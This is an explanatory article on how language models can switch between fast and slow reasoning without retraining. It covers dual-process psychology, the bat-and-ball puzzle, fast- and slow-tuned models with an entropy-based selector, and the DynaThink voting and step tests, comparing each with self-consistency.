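# Switching between fast and slow reasoning in language models without training: methods and granularity

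## Fast and slow reasoning in people and in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation. A handful of tokens is enough for some questions, but on others the model does better if it first writes a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before a final answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. Switching methods are meant to match the amount of reasoning to the work. Their designers often call the quick way of answering System 1 and the longer way System 2, after psychologists' names for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Many of these methods need no further training of the model. They differ most in granularity, the size of the unit of work after which the way of reasoning can change: a whole question, a complete solution, a single step or a single token.

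### The psychology of two speeds

The modern form of the distinction dates from the 1970s, when Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans studied a selection task in which people repeatedly failed to apply logical rules they could state when asked. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), they proposed that a fast process, driven by surface features of the problem, often determined the choice, while a slower one attempted the logic and frequently made up reasons afterwards. Similar theories multiplied over the next two decades. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 to avoid favouring any one of them, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the labels.

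The standard illustration of fast and slow reasoning is a price puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x is five cents. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave this puzzle and two others like it to 3,428 people, most of them university students. A third of them solved none of the three, and 17% solved all of them.

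Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents, but never the reverse. People also did much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and differ by 13 cents, presumably because no answer comes to mind immediately and they have to calculate. Those who got the original puzzle wrong also thought it was easier, guessing that 92% of people would solve it, while those who got it right guessed 62%, so the mistake came with no feeling of difficulty that might have prompted people to check their answer.

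Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, explain such errors with a default-interventionist account, in which a fast process produces an intuitive answer that stands unless slow thinking intervenes and replaces it. Other theorists, including Steven Sloman, propose that the two processes run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In three of these, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and only 10% when it was not. Time pressure increases the influence of belief and reduces logical accuracy. This suggests that time pressure does more than make the task harder, since added difficulty alone would probably lead to more guessing, which would weaken the influence of both belief and logic.

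Critics have long objected that thinking varies by degree rather than dividing into two systems. Evans and Stanovich partly agree. They now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing because the labels System 1 and System 2 suggest exactly two systems in the brain, when the fast processes are many and varied. They also accept that deliberate thinking ranges from casual to careful, but they place that continuum within Type 2. They distinguish Type 2 by its reliance on working memory and its capacity for hypothetical thought, which slowness usually accompanies. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary in the same journal issue, found their default-interventionist model hard to tell from the single-process model they were arguing against. The dispute matters less for engineering than for psychology, since a designer can build two settings whether or not human thinking has two types, and experiments on a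 language model tuned toward each style have found a continuum between them.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) raises a more awkward problem for designers, which is how a reasoner knows when to stop trusting the fast answer. Slow thinking can't notice a conflict with the fast answer until it has worked out its own, so the usual account, in which it monitors fast thinking and steps in when the two conflict, requires it to be running already. Running both all the time avoids this problem but wastes effort whenever they agree. De Neys also presents evidence that fast thinking is more accurate than its reputation suggests. In experiments that ask people for an immediate answer under time pressure or mental load, and then for a considered one, those who end up right on the bat-and-ball problem were often right the first time. One large study covering a wide range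 of similar tasks found that preventing deliberation cut accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

Language models face almost the same difficulty as people in deciding when to reason slowly. A method that had to compute the slow answer to learn whether the fast one was wrong would save no computation. A method therefore needs a switch signal, a measurement that triggers the change from fast to slow reasoning and takes less computation than the reasoning it may avoid. If fast answers are often right, a signal that triggers slow reasoning too often will lose most of the saving.

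### Language models on the bat-and-ball problem

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave problems of this kind to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is a clean early comparison of the same model with and without written reasoning. Because the training data probably included the original puzzles and their solutions, the team wrote 150 new ones, fifty modelled on each of Frederick's three. They also wrote fifty questions that rest on a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. For comparison, they recruited 500 people and excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help.

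The smallest models mostly failed to interpret the puzzles correctly. Larger models made the same mistake as humans, and made it more often. ChatGPT almost never made it. The table shows the share of each kind of answer on the 150 puzzles; the remaining answers were wrong in some other way.

| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive but wrong | Answers with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | almost none |
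| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 97% |
| ChatGPT-4 | about 95% | 0% | about 85% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 0% |

Adding a single sentence to the prompt switched GPT-3-davinci-003 from fast to slow reasoning. Its correct answers rose by 23 percentage points, but other kinds of error rose by 28, because the model often set up the algebra badly or made mistakes in working it out. It made the characteristic mistake less often but was still not good at the problem. By contrast, forbidding ChatGPT-4 to reason in writing lowered its accuracy by only seven points, and ChatGPT-3.5 showed no measurable loss. Most of the tokens these two models used for reasoning on these puzzles therefore improved their accuracy very little.

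Practice can also turn a task that needs slow reasoning into one that fast reasoning can handle. Hagendorff and colleagues showed GPT-3-davinci-003 solved examples before each new puzzle and let it answer directly. Its accuracy on the puzzles about machines and widgets rose from 2% to 92% after two examples, though the right answer to these puzzles repeats a number from the question. On the bat-and-ball type, accuracy rose from zero to about 78% after thirty examples. The team suspected that ChatGPT's training data included enough similar puzzles for it to answer them by something like intuition. If so, a question's difficulty depends partly on the model, and a switch that suits one model may not suit its successor.

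### What the labels stand for

Hagendorff and colleagues describe language models as System 1 thinkers on the surface, because each token comes from a single pass through the network, with no chance to reconsider. The model can deliberate only by using its own text as a notepad, which it rereads before producing the next token. Roitman, in a self-published practitioner's guide, reverses the labels. He calls a language model System 2 because it works token by token, and uses System 1 for a classifier that returns a decision in one pass, such as "spam" with a probability of 0.7. Both describe the mechanism correctly, but they compare the language model with different things.

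Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, place the distinction between fast and slow thinking inside the language model, as most switching methods do. They use such models as a theory of the human mind, and they treat an immediate answer or a short chain of thought as fast thinking and a long chain as slow thinking. The same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, produce both. On this view, deliberation is a learned habit of writing more before answering and doesn't need a second system.

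Even among methods for switching, the two names cover at least four contrasts. A mode is any one of the ways of reasoning that a method can switch between, and it is safer to ask of each method what its modes are than to rely on the labels. (Evans and Stanovich use "mode" more narrowly, for styles of deliberate thinking that shade into one another. Short and long chains of thought would probably count as modes in their sense too.)

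| Fast mode | Slow mode | What a count of output tokens leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Short chain of thought | Long chain of thought | Little, apart from the growing cost of rereading a long text |
| Narrow search: few candidate next steps | Wide search: many candidates, of which the method keeps the best | The work of scoring the candidates |
| Small model | Large model | The higher price of each token from the large model |
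| Extended reasoning off | Extended reasoning on | Nothing, if the count includes reasoning hidden from the user |

The last contrast has become a product feature. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought, with checking and backtracking, before it answers. A hybrid-reasoning model makes that behaviour optional or adjustable. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, let programmers turn extended reasoning on and cap it at a budget of tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released that April, had an on-off switch that users could also set by typing in the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini offered three levels of effort rather than an explicit token budget. In each case, someone outside the model chooses the setting before the answer begins, which leaves open how to choose it well.

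Researchers usually report savings in output tokens, because a model needs one pass through its network for every token it writes. An answer of 2,000 tokens therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many passes as one of 20. Reading the question takes less time per token, because the model can process all of it at once. Counting output tokens works well when one model does all the writing. With two models, a fairer measure is c₁T₁ + c₂T₂, where T is the number of tokens each model writes and c is its cost per token. A method that halves the tokens by sending everything to a model ten times as expensive per token increases the cost fivefold. Token counts also don't measure waiting time very well, since five short solutions written in parallel may use as many tokens as one long solution but finish much sooner.

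### Signals from inside and outside the model

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each token. Entropy is about 0.08 bits if one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely, and 2 bits if four are. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the sense of conflict people report on the bat-and-ball problem resembles a high-entropy state, in which "10 cents" and the start of an equation are both plausible continuations.

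Entropy takes almost no extra compute, since the model already produces the probabilities. But it only measures uncertainty, and a model can be confident and wrong. If the model puts nearly all the probability on the wrong answer, "10 cents", entropy is low, and a method that switches to slow reasoning only when entropy is high will not switch. Similarly, Frederick's respondents found the puzzle easy because they had missed the catch.

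A separately trained model called a process reward model (PRM) can catch some of these confident errors. It reads a partial solution and scores each step for likely correctness, so it could give a low score to the line "so the ball costs 10 cents" regardless of the first model's confidence. But the PRM has to run at every step it scores, and it also makes mistakes.

### Training-free switching at four granularities

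A switching method is training-free if it leaves the weights of the answering model unchanged. The two instructions that Hagendorff and colleagues used, one asking for algebra and the other for the shortest possible answer, are about the simplest example; the experimenters did the switching themselves. A training-free method may still rely on a PRM, which took data and computation to build, or need a set of sample questions to calibrate a threshold. Trained methods instead build the choice into the weights. Dualformer (2024) learns from reasoning traces with parts deleted at random, so that one model can answer with or without a trace. System-1.x (2024) trains a controller to send the easy parts of a planning problem to a fast planner and the hard parts to a slow one.

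The effect of granularity is easiest to see on a single problem. A school must take 130 pupils on a trip, and each bus holds 40 pupils and costs $250. How much will the buses cost? Dividing 130 by 40 gives 3.25, so the school needs four buses, which cost $1,000. The only tricky step is rounding up, and a hasty solver who skips it multiplies 3.25 by $250 and answers $812.50.

Query-level switching chooses a mode from the question, before the model writes any of the answer. The method might use the length of the problem or a small classifier's estimate of its difficulty. This question looks easy because it has three numbers and familiar objects, so the method may well choose the fast mode, and nothing later will correct the answer of $812.50. In the slow mode, the model would have reasoned at length about the division and the multiplication as well. Query-level switching adds little computation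 because it makes only one decision and discards no work.

In solution-level switching, the model first writes one or more complete solutions in the fast mode. Based on these, the method either accepts an answer or uses more compute. Suppose that three fast attempts end in $812.50, $1,000 and $750. The disagreement is a reason to start again in the slow mode. If all three had ended in $812.50, the method would have accepted that answer even though it is wrong. This can happen because attempts by the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Whenever the method switches, the fast drafts add to the compute used for the slow solution.

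Step-level switching can change modes at each reasoning step. The model divides 130 by 40 in the fast mode, and a process reward model (PRM) gives the step a high score. The model then writes that 3.25 buses should be hired, and the PRM gives this step a low score. The method generates several alternatives to the step, or uses a larger model, and keeps the version that rounds up to four. It then returns to the fast mode for the multiplication. The method spends extra effort only on the tricky steps, provided that the PRM gives bad steps low scores and the solution can be divided into steps. It must also run the PRM on every step, including the easy ones.

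Token-level switching changes how the model reasons partway through a sentence. After the model has written that the school needs to hire, the next token might be "3" with a probability of 0.5, "4" with 0.45, or something else with 0.05. The entropy is about 1.2 bits, and a method that detects such peaks could make the model slow down here, for instance by inserting a word like "Wait" that tends to trigger checking. A few tokens later, after "4 × 250 =", the probability is concentrated again and the model can return to fast reasoning. This avoids discarding a finished draft. But entropy also peaks when the choice doesn't affect the answer, as when a sentence could equally well open with "So" or "Therefore", and a method that acts on single tokens has to distinguish these choices from ones that matter, such as whether to hire three buses or four.

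## Which tasks gain from slow reasoning: one model tuned both ways

Switching is only worthwhile if slow reasoning helps with some tasks and is wasted or harmful on others. To find out which tasks benefit, Ziabari and colleagues (2025) tuned two copies of the same language model, one towards fast reasoning and the other towards slow, and compared them on arithmetic, symbolic puzzles and commonsense questions. A later version of their paper, *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, adds a selector that chooses between the two copies' answers.

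### Two thousand questions with two answers each

The tuning data consist of 2,000 questions, mostly about everyday judgements, each with a fast-style and a slow-style answer. They cover ten heuristics and biases from the psychological literature, such as overconfidence and anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information). One question is whether you believe you will ace an interview. The fast answer is a confident yes followed by a list of strengths. The slow answer is that confidence helps but you should prepare. Both count as valid because a sensible person might give either.

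The team wrote one question with both answers for each heuristic. They gave these examples to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with definitions and a description of how each style would approach the question, and had it generate the rest. They then reviewed and revised about 20% of the responses by hand. Some of the examples look weak. The published list uses the same question about a new seafood restaurant to illustrate three of the ten heuristics, including the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take).

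GPT-4o's slow answers were much longer than its fast ones, so a model tuned on them might just have learned to write more. Whenever the two differed by more than 15 tokens, the team had GPT-4o even out their lengths, which brought the averages to 82 tokens for fast answers and 84 for slow ones. "Fast" and "slow" here therefore mainly refer to styles of answering, not to short and long chains of thought. A fast answer commits to the first plausible judgement, while a slow one weighs considerations.

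Ziabari and colleagues tuned two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). Both methods adjust a model's weights to make the preferred answer to a question more likely relative to a rejected one. DPO measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model, while SimPO needs no copy. The researchers always labeled the slow answer as preferred to train the slow version, and swapped the labels to train the fast version.

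### Accuracy by type of task

The original comparison used ten benchmarks. Six contain arithmetic word problems. Two are symbolic: joining the last letters of several words, and working out which side of a coin faces up after a series of flips. The other two test common sense, CommonsenseQA with multiple-choice questions and StrategyQA with yes-or-no questions. The table gives Llama's accuracy, and each of its first two rows is an average over a group of benchmarks.

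| Benchmarks | Untuned | Slow-tuned, DPO | Fast-tuned, DPO | Slow-tuned, SimPO | Fast-tuned, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (six) | 79.8% | 82.8% | 76.3% | 83.0% | 78.4% |
| Symbolic (two) | 89.1% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.4% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| StrategyQA | 67.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% | 67.4% | 67.7% |

Two models, two tuning methods and ten benchmarks give 40 comparisons between a slow-tuned and a fast-tuned version. The slow-tuned version did better in all 32 comparisons on arithmetic and symbolic tasks, and the fast-tuned version did better in all eight on commonsense tasks.

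The sizes of the differences are much less consistent. On arithmetic, slow-tuned Llama led by an average of 6.5 points with DPO and 4.6 with SimPO, while slow-tuned Mistral led by only about 2.4. DPO tuning towards the slow style also helped Llama less on GSM8K, a set of school problems that take several steps, than on AddSub, which contains simple addition and subtraction problems. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 79.4% on GSM8K and from 82.5% to 89.9% on AddSub. The AddSub problems that only the slow-tuned version solved tended to have answers with more digits after the decimal point. Slow tuning may therefore have made Llama more precise with decimals without making it much better at planning long solutions.

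On SingleEq, whose problems each need a single equation, the slow-tuned DPO version scored 94.4% and the fast-tuned DPO version scored 77.2%. Most of this 17-point gap came from the fast-tuned version getting worse, since the untuned model scored 90.7%.

The symbolic results are weaker evidence. On the coin problem, the two DPO versions of Llama scored 93.8% and 93.4%, both slightly below the untuned model. Every version of Mistral scored under 50% on the same problem, which has only two possible answers, and none got more than 9% of the letter puzzles right.

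Ziabari and colleagues also tried the usual way to get slow reasoning without training, which is to prompt the model to work step by step. The prompt changed Llama's accuracy by less than a point on nine of the ten benchmarks. They suggest that the model had already learned to write out its steps from its training data. For this model, then, prompting alone would not have produced two modes different enough to be worth switching between.

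### Confidence, hedging and the range in between

The two versions also differed in how sure they seemed. The slow-tuned version gave lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote on all three types of task, and it used more hedge words such as "might" and "possibly" on arithmetic and commonsense questions. The researchers also used another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, to judge whether the opening sentences of a response gave a definite answer. The fast-tuned version gave definite answers more often on commonsense questions, with a clear gap within the first three sentences, but not on arithmetic or symbolic tasks.

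Ziabari and colleagues connect this uncertainty with a tendency to explore other lines of reasoning, which would help on arithmetic. That is possible, but at least part of the uncertainty could have a simpler explanation. The fast answers in the tuning data are assertive and the slow ones are full of qualifications, so the models may have learned the tone of their examples along with the reasoning.

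To test intermediate styles, the team tuned seven more versions of Llama on mixed data. The slow answer was preferred in an eighth of the pairs for the first version, a quarter for the second, and so on up to seven-eighths. As the share of slow answers grew, accuracy rose steadily on arithmetic and symbolic tasks and fell steadily on commonsense tasks. The correlation was strong on every benchmark (r² above 0.9), though accuracy changed little on some. On the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith, the fully fast and fully slow versions differed by at most a third of a point.

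This gradual change fits the view of psychologists who hold that thinking varies by degree, but it doesn't show that each answer became slightly more deliberate. Average accuracy would follow the same smooth curve if the model answered a growing share of questions in the full slow style and the rest in the full fast style. A method could adjust the amount of deliberation gradually if intermediate styles exist, but with only two styles it would have to switch between them.

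### A selector that compares two finished answers

The selector in the later version of the paper works on each question separately, and its switch signal is entropy. It goes through these steps:

1. The fast-tuned and the slow-tuned model each write a complete response to the question.
2. For each response, the selector takes the entropy at every token and computes the average, which shows how uncertain the model was overall.
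3. It also computes the variance of the entropy, which shows how much that uncertainty fluctuated along the way.
4. It combines the two numbers into a score, in essence S = w × (average entropy) + (1 − w) × (variance of entropy).
5. It returns the response with the lower score.

The best results came with w = 0.4, which gives average entropy a weight of 0.4 and variance a weight of 0.6. Suppose, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, that the fast response has an average entropy of 0.2 and a variance of 0.7, while the slow response has 0.6 and 0.2. The scores are 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50 for the fast response and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 for the slow one. The selector returns the slow response because its score is lower, even though its average entropy is higher. With w = 0.8, the fast response would have won, by 0.30 to 0.52. The low weight reflects the idea that steady uncertainty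 is a better sign than fluctuating confidence. In the team's data, correct responses tended to have both low entropy and low variance.

The weighting also matters because the slow-tuned model is less confident on every type of task. Average entropy alone would therefore tend to favour the fast response, even on arithmetic, where the slow one is more often right.

Although the selector needs no training, the system as a whole does, because preference tuning produces the fast and slow models that the selector chooses between.

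The selector also saves no computation, because it can't compare the responses until both exist. Every question gets a fast and a slow response, and the system discards one of them. Ziabari and colleagues acknowledge that this doubles both the computation and the memory required. The system chooses at the level of the complete solution, but it never skips the slow mode. A fair comparison using the same amount of computation would be two attempts by the slow-tuned model, with the same score used to choose between them.

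Ziabari and colleagues report that the combined system came out ahead on nearly all of their benchmarks. Averaged over the ten original benchmarks, DPO-tuned Llama scores 77.6% if it always uses the fast style and 80.9% if it always uses the slow one. Picking the better style for each benchmark would raise this to 81.8%, a gain of less than a point over always answering slowly. With SimPO, that gain shrinks to 0.3 points. Such a rule, which would send arithmetic to the slow version and commonsense to the fast one, would need only one response per question. The selector needs two, so to justify the extra computation it has to beat this rule by recognising which response is right for individual questions within a benchmark. The team compared values of w on the benchmarks themselves, so the accuracy reported for the best value is probably slightly too high.

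### Does fast reasoning suit commonsense?

It is tempting to conclude from these results that a switch should send commonsense questions to the fast mode. The eight wins out of eight are some support for this, and the later version of the paper reaches the same verdict after adding three more commonsense benchmarks. But the wins owe more to the slow-tuned models getting worse than to the fast-tuned ones getting better. With DPO, fast tuning raised Llama's score by 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.7 on StrategyQA, which is 17 more correct answers out of 1,221 and 15 more out of 2,290. (For Mistral, the published baseline on CommonsenseQA conflicts with the gains printed beside it, so only the comparison between its tuned versions is safe.)

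Llama's only large gap is on StrategyQA, where the DPO versions differ by 7.3 points. With SimPO, the gap on the same 2,000 questions was 0.35 points, or eight questions. If StrategyQA favoured fast thinking, the tuning method should not have mattered so much. Mistral shows a similar pattern, with a gap of 8.7 points under DPO and 1.8 under SimPO. DPO may have pushed the slow style so far that the models hedged on yes-or-no questions.

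StrategyQA is also an odd example of a task for intuition. The paper that introduced it is titled *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, a question that takes at least two facts and a comparison of dates to answer. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) groups StrategyQA with GSM8K as a "System 2" task that needs explicit multi-step reasoning. The label one accepts partly determines whether the benchmark counts as evidence for fast thinking on commonsense or for a flaw in the slow tuning.

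CommonsenseQA is closer to what people usually mean by commonsense, but it rewards the typical answer. When asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, the slow-tuned model chose "encourage" instead of the expected "tell story", reasoning that the teacher might encourage quiet behaviour. When asked what happens to someone who keeps buying and never saves, it chose "losing money" instead of "go broke". These answers are defensible, and more thought would not necessarily have led to the expected ones. The fast answers in the tuning data were written to follow popular opinion and first impressions, while the slow ones resist them. Tuning on such pairs could shift a model towards or away from the conventional choice without changing how much it reasons. This can't explain all the results, because the slow style also helped with arithmetic, and the sample questions from the tuning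 data contain no sums.

The models' age is a further reason for caution, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and Mistral's model from 2023, and neither is a reasoning model. Tests of newer models also need finer distinctions than arithmetic versus commonsense, for instance between mathematics, science and code. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on decisions such as whether a message is phishing, and found that explicit reasoning made open language models more accurate. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning per question, Qwen3.8-27B reached 75.6% accuracy, against 72.6% for Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be turned off, did best with 81.1%, at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model.

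Chen and colleagues did not isolate commonsense, and Jev differs from Qwen in more than the amount of reasoning, so their results don't refute the earlier finding. In their results, models that answer without writing came closest to the best language models on filtering, grouping, ranking, retrieval and dialogue, and remained behind on knowledge and forecasting. In much of the first group, the input already contains the material to be judged. Whether it does may be a better guide to when fast reasoning is enough than whether a question sounds like commonsense.

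## DynaThink: agreement among sampled answers as the signal

Unlike the selector just described, a solution-level method that saves computation has to accept some fast answers without generating the slow ones. *DynaThink* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this by having a model answer each question several times and stopping when enough of the answers agree. It is an early-stopping version of an older technique called self-consistency.

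### Sampling and voting

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can produce different solutions to the same question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought per question, extracted the final answer from each and returned the most common one. This is the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the final answer of the i-th solution and each match counts as 1.

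Voting works if many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer while mistakes scatter over different wrong ones. On GSM8K's school math problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one solution and 74.4% with voting. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%. The model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so agreement among its answers was a better sign of correctness than its confidence in each solution.

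Self-consistency needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It also doesn't help a model that never finds the right answer. For example, UL2-20B, a smaller model, scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, whether it sampled one solution or 40.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on GSM8K, the share of solutions that agreed with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy. They proposed using this share as a measure of the model's uncertainty, which makes the technique useful for switching. They noted that 5 or 10 samples usually bring most of the gain, but a fixed number means drawing as many samples for an easy question as for a hard one.

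### A voting test and a step test

DynaThink varies the number of samples. It takes a whole set of questions and works in rounds:

1. The model answers every open question n times, where n starts small, for instance at two.
2. In the voting test, an answer passes if more than half of the solutions to its question end in it.
3. In the step test, the winning answer passes if it also has the solution with the fewest reasoning steps.
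4. The method returns the answers that pass both tests as fast answers and closes those questions.
5. Every other question goes into another round with a larger n.
6. When a round closes no questions at all, the loop ends and the remaining questions count as slow. In the main experiments, an ordinary majority vote settles them.

Under the last rule, a hard question gets another round only if some other question has just passed. This rule suits a benchmark, where all the questions are available at once, better than a chatbot that receives them one at a time.

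Pan and colleagues illustrate the tests with three questions and four attempts at each.

| Question | Votes | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One answer has more than half | The winning answer has the fewest | Accepted as fast |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | Winning answer four, other answer three | Another round |
| 3 | 2 to 2 | No winner to check | Another round |

On question 2, one solution with a different answer keeps the other three from passing the step test because it is one step shorter. The school trip from the first section shows why this is risky. The correct solution has three steps, while the wrong one skips the rounding and has two. If three attempts give $1,000 and one gives $812.50, the right answer wins the vote but fails the step test. If the counts are reversed, the wrong answer passes both tests and DynaThink returns it.

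A stricter voting threshold improves accuracy but lets fewer questions through. In a comparison using GPT-3.5-Turbo, requiring all attempts to agree let through about 30% of the questions, while requiring more than half to agree let through about 80%, with accuracy 4–6% lower. Pan and colleagues chose the looser rule. It filters out no yes-or-no questions when the number of attempts is odd, since one of the two answers must then have more than half the votes. StrategyQA, one of their six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions.

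### Results at three or four queries per question

The models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. All three comparisons below used prompts without worked examples. MATH contains competition problems, and MathQA contains multiple-choice word problems.

| Model and benchmark | DynaThink | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MATH (700 questions) | 45% with 2,758 queries | 41.9% with 2,758 queries |
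| GPT-4, MathQA (1,000 questions) | 73.8% with 2,827 queries | 71.7% with 3,000 queries |
| GPT-4, GSM8K (1,000 questions) | 81.6% with 2,912 queries | 79.4% with 3,000 queries |

In each row, DynaThink got about 21 or 22 more questions right. It used 6% fewer queries on MathQA, 3% fewer on GSM8K and no fewer on MATH, so the benefit was mostly accuracy. These figures may overstate the savings in computation, because the queries removed from easy questions would probably have produced shorter solutions than the ones added to hard questions.

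Both methods were also working with only three or four attempts per question on average. With so few, ties and narrow wins are common, and moving an attempt from a settled question to a contested one can easily change the result. The advantage might well shrink with the 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used. (The method that Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, later tested as DynaThink uses a confidence probe instead of votes and step counts.)

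Pan and colleagues did not compare DynaThink with earlier rules for stopping self-consistency. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) had introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after every sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. Its simpler version considers only the top two answers. If every split between them is assumed equally likely before sampling, the probability that the leader is the model's more frequent answer is 81% after a 3–1 vote and 97% after a 4–0 vote. With a 95% threshold, this version would therefore stop at 4–0 but continue at 3–1, where DynaThink's voting test is already satisfied. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) has a still simpler rule, which samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch match.

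Later rules add other information. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, combine the votes with the model's confidence, and cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 on five benchmarks while staying within 0.4 points of self-consistency's accuracy. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes BlendASC, which divides one budget across a set of questions based on how uncertain each is, much as DynaThink's rounds do. Some rules also have statistical guarantees. One, described in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, so it is the answer the model would give most often, though it may still be wrong.

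### When a model repeats its mistakes

A model's average accuracy doesn't determine how much majority voting helps. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each attempt, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. But a model with the same average accuracy might always answer 70% of the questions correctly and always give the same wrong answer to each of the others. Voting then leaves accuracy at 70%, and the wrong answers are unanimous.

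*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls unanimous errors self-consistent errors, and counts an error as one if 15 further samples all repeat it. No voting threshold can catch them. They may be common where a model's answers hardly vary. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. For the group that the predictions represented worst, five runs were statistically no better than one. Predicting votes is very different from arithmetic, but these results show that five samples are not always five independent pieces of evidence.

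One remedy is to produce the answers in different ways. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) compares a solution in words with one written as a computer program, and uses their agreement to decide when to stop sampling. An arithmetic error is unlikely to appear in both, but a misreading of the question could. Other methods compare answers from different models.

Agreement is an even weaker signal when the answers come from one unfinished solution. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly extracted a provisional answer from a chain of thought while the model was still writing it, and simulated stopping once three confident answers in a row matched. Those answers were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished. Neighbouring answers share nearly all their reasoning, so a match between them is poor evidence that they are right.

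### Whether fewer steps mean a better answer

Pan and colleagues justify the step test by arguing that errors accumulate. If every step has a 95% chance of being right, a three-step solution is right 86% of the time and a six-step solution 74%. This assumes that extra steps only add opportunities for error, but in the bus problem the extra step makes the answer right.

To support the test, DynaThink drew 200 questions from each of three benchmarks (GSM8K, MathQA and AQuA, a set of algebra questions) and had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer each question two, five and ten times. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

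That pattern could arise even if length didn't predict correctness for any given question. If the model takes two steps on easy questions and gets 90% right, but takes six steps on hard ones and gets 50% right, longer solutions are less accurate overall, even though choosing the shortest solution to a question would gain nothing. The step test compares solutions to the same question, so it needs evidence that the shorter ones are more often correct. Length could be a useful warning without causing errors, since a model that has made a mistake may write more steps as it runs into further problems.

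Later studies of reasoning models compared solutions to the same problem and found that shorter ones tended to be correct more often. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 solutions per question from four models and compared the accuracy of the shortest, the longest and a random one. On competition mathematics, Nvidia's LN-Super-49B scored 63.4% with the shortest solution, 47.7% with a random one and 28.9% with the longest. The much larger R1-670B scored 83.3%, 78.2% and 58.9%. *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that two small reasoning models wrote over 5,000 more tokens, on average, when they got a problem wrong than when they got the same problem right.

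Hassid and colleagues also divided the questions into thirds by difficulty, measured by how often each model succeeded. LN-Super-49B's correct solutions in mathematics averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 12,400 on the hardest, so a single length limit for all questions would cut off many correct solutions. Short solutions also lost their advantage on the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where all four models' correct solutions were on average at least as long as their incorrect ones.

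Models closer in age to GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the opposite pattern. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, sampled 50 solutions per question from GPT-3 and Codex, a related model from OpenAI. Taking a majority vote over only the 30 or 40 solutions with the most steps usually worked best, and using only those with the fewest steps was always worse than using all 50. The gains were small (Codex rose from 82.6% to 82.9% on GSM8K), but they count against DynaThink's rule. Fu and colleagues suspected that short solutions rely on shortcuts, as the hasty bus solution does.

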